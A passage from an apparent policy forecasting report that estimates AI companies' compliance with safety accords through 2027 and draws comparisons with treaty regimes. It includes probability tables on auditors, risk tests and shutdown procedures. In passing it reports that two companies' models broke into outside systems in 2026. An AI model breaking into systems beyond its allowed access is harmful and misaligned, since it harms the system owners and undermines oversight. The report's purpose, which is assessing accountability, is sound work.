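The middle figure of 12 points is a reasonable working estimate, but the uncertainty is much larger than the effect. The difference is minus 11 points if the treaty rows are at the bottom of their ranges and the others are at the top, and plus 38 if the reverse is true. Governments may also have made law mostly where compliance was already feasible, as they did with CFCs, so 12 points could be too high.

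The effect is also more uneven than the average suggests. The two tanker rules belonged to the same treaty, yet their compliance rates are 55 points apart. Among the four regimes that were costly and hard to observe, only the tanker discharge limits were backed by a treaty, and their compliance rate was 40 percent, compared with an average of 43 percent for the other three. In this small sample, legal backing did not raise compliance where breaches were hard to see.

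Excluding the treaty rows, the late 2026 scores imply a conduct rate of 65 percent, and adding 12 points for legal force gives 77 percent. That is plausible for duties the public or a regulator can check, such as publishing test results when a model comes out. A rate nearer 43 percent is more realistic for what companies do during training and internal use, until regulators or embedded evaluators can see it.

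### Forecasts to the end of 2027

The ranges in the first table should contain the result about four times in five. The second table gives ranges for probabilities, which show how far a reader could reasonably disagree. Forecasts based on the Seoul record draw on what the same or similar companies did with their safety frameworks.

| What companies will have done | Forecast (range) | Date | Test | Basis |
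|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed that a board committee reviewed compliance with the accord | 4 of 6 (2–6) | 31 March 2027 | A public statement or filing by the company | Seoul record |
| Named an outside auditor under the accord | 5 of 6 (4–6) | 31 December 2027 | The company or the auditor names the firm publicly | Seoul record |
| Published that auditor's findings | 1 of 6 (0–3) | 31 December 2027 | A document giving the auditor's own view of whether the controls work | Panel |
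| Avoided any known break-in by their models in 2027 | 4 of 6 (2–5) | 31 December 2027 | No incident confirmed by the company, a victim or a government | Panel and the 2026 incidents |
| Published risk tests by release day for every new flagship model in 2027 | 3 of 5 frontier developers (2–5) | 31 December 2027 | Dated reports covering at least cyber and biological risks | Panel and Seoul record |
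| Described a tested shutdown procedure under the Paris call | 3 of 10 (1–5) | 31 December 2027 | A public account that covers training and internal use | Seoul record |
| Published risk thresholds, among the five large Chinese companies named above | 1 of 5 (0–3) | 31 December 2027 | A company document that defines them | Seoul record |

All six accord signatories eventually published a safety framework. They will probably hire auditors too, because doing so is cheap and the White House has set a date. The forecast is five instead of six because the signatories did not promise to name the auditor.

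The forecast probability that companies will publish audit findings is low because neither INPO nor the chemical association routinely published its reviews. However, a company could release an auditor's overall conclusion without revealing security weaknesses.

Two of the six signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, had models break into outside systems in 2026. If these two companies' models do so again in 2027 and no others do, four companies will have kept the strictest part of the accord, the same number that the panel's 68 percent implies. That count could wrongly include companies whose models broke in somewhere without anybody noticing.

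A promise to test every flagship model on time is harder to keep than it looks, because a single lapse breaks it. If a developer releases five flagship models in a year and has a 90 percent chance of reporting on time for each, it has a 59 percent chance of a perfect record. Among five such developers, about three would be expected to have perfect records. California's law requires a report by the time a new frontier model comes out, and the forecast would be lower without that requirement.

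The Paris forecast starts from the 40 percent of Seoul signatories that had written down conditions for halting development. It is below 40 percent because a tested procedure takes more work than written conditions, and because half the companies on the longer Paris list never signed in Seoul. The Chinese forecast is low because none of the three Chinese signatories in Seoul had published a framework by December 2025.

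| Event by 31 December 2027 | Probability (range) | Test | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI both have outside evaluators embedded | 70% (50–85) | Each names an organisation whose staff work inside the company | Seoul record |
| The EU fines a developer of general-purpose AI under the AI Act | 10% (3–25) | A published Commission decision | Panel |
| The FTC brings a case over a broken AI safety promise | 15% (5–30) | A public complaint or settlement that cites the promise | Mostly judgement |
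| A frontier developer is publicly shown to have released a model above its own threshold without the required safeguards | 30% (10–50) | An admission, an official finding or leaked test records | Panel |

The probability of an EU fine is low because regimes in the panel were slow to impose penalties. Penalties for European carmakers took 14 years, and few governments in Europe have recently fined formula makers for breaking the breast-milk code. The AI Office could move faster because it already has its powers, but investigations and appeals take time.

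The last forecast shows why a year without a known breach would be only weak evidence that developers had kept their word. Suppose three of the five frontier developers have to choose in 2027 between delaying a model and breaking their own rules. If each complies with a probability of 68 percent, the chance of at least one breach is 69 percent. If that probability is 43 percent, the chance is 92 percent. But if only a quarter of breaches become public by the end of the year, the chance that the public learns of at least one falls to 22 percent in the first case and 37 percent in the second. Both the quarter and the number of developers who will face the choice are guesses.
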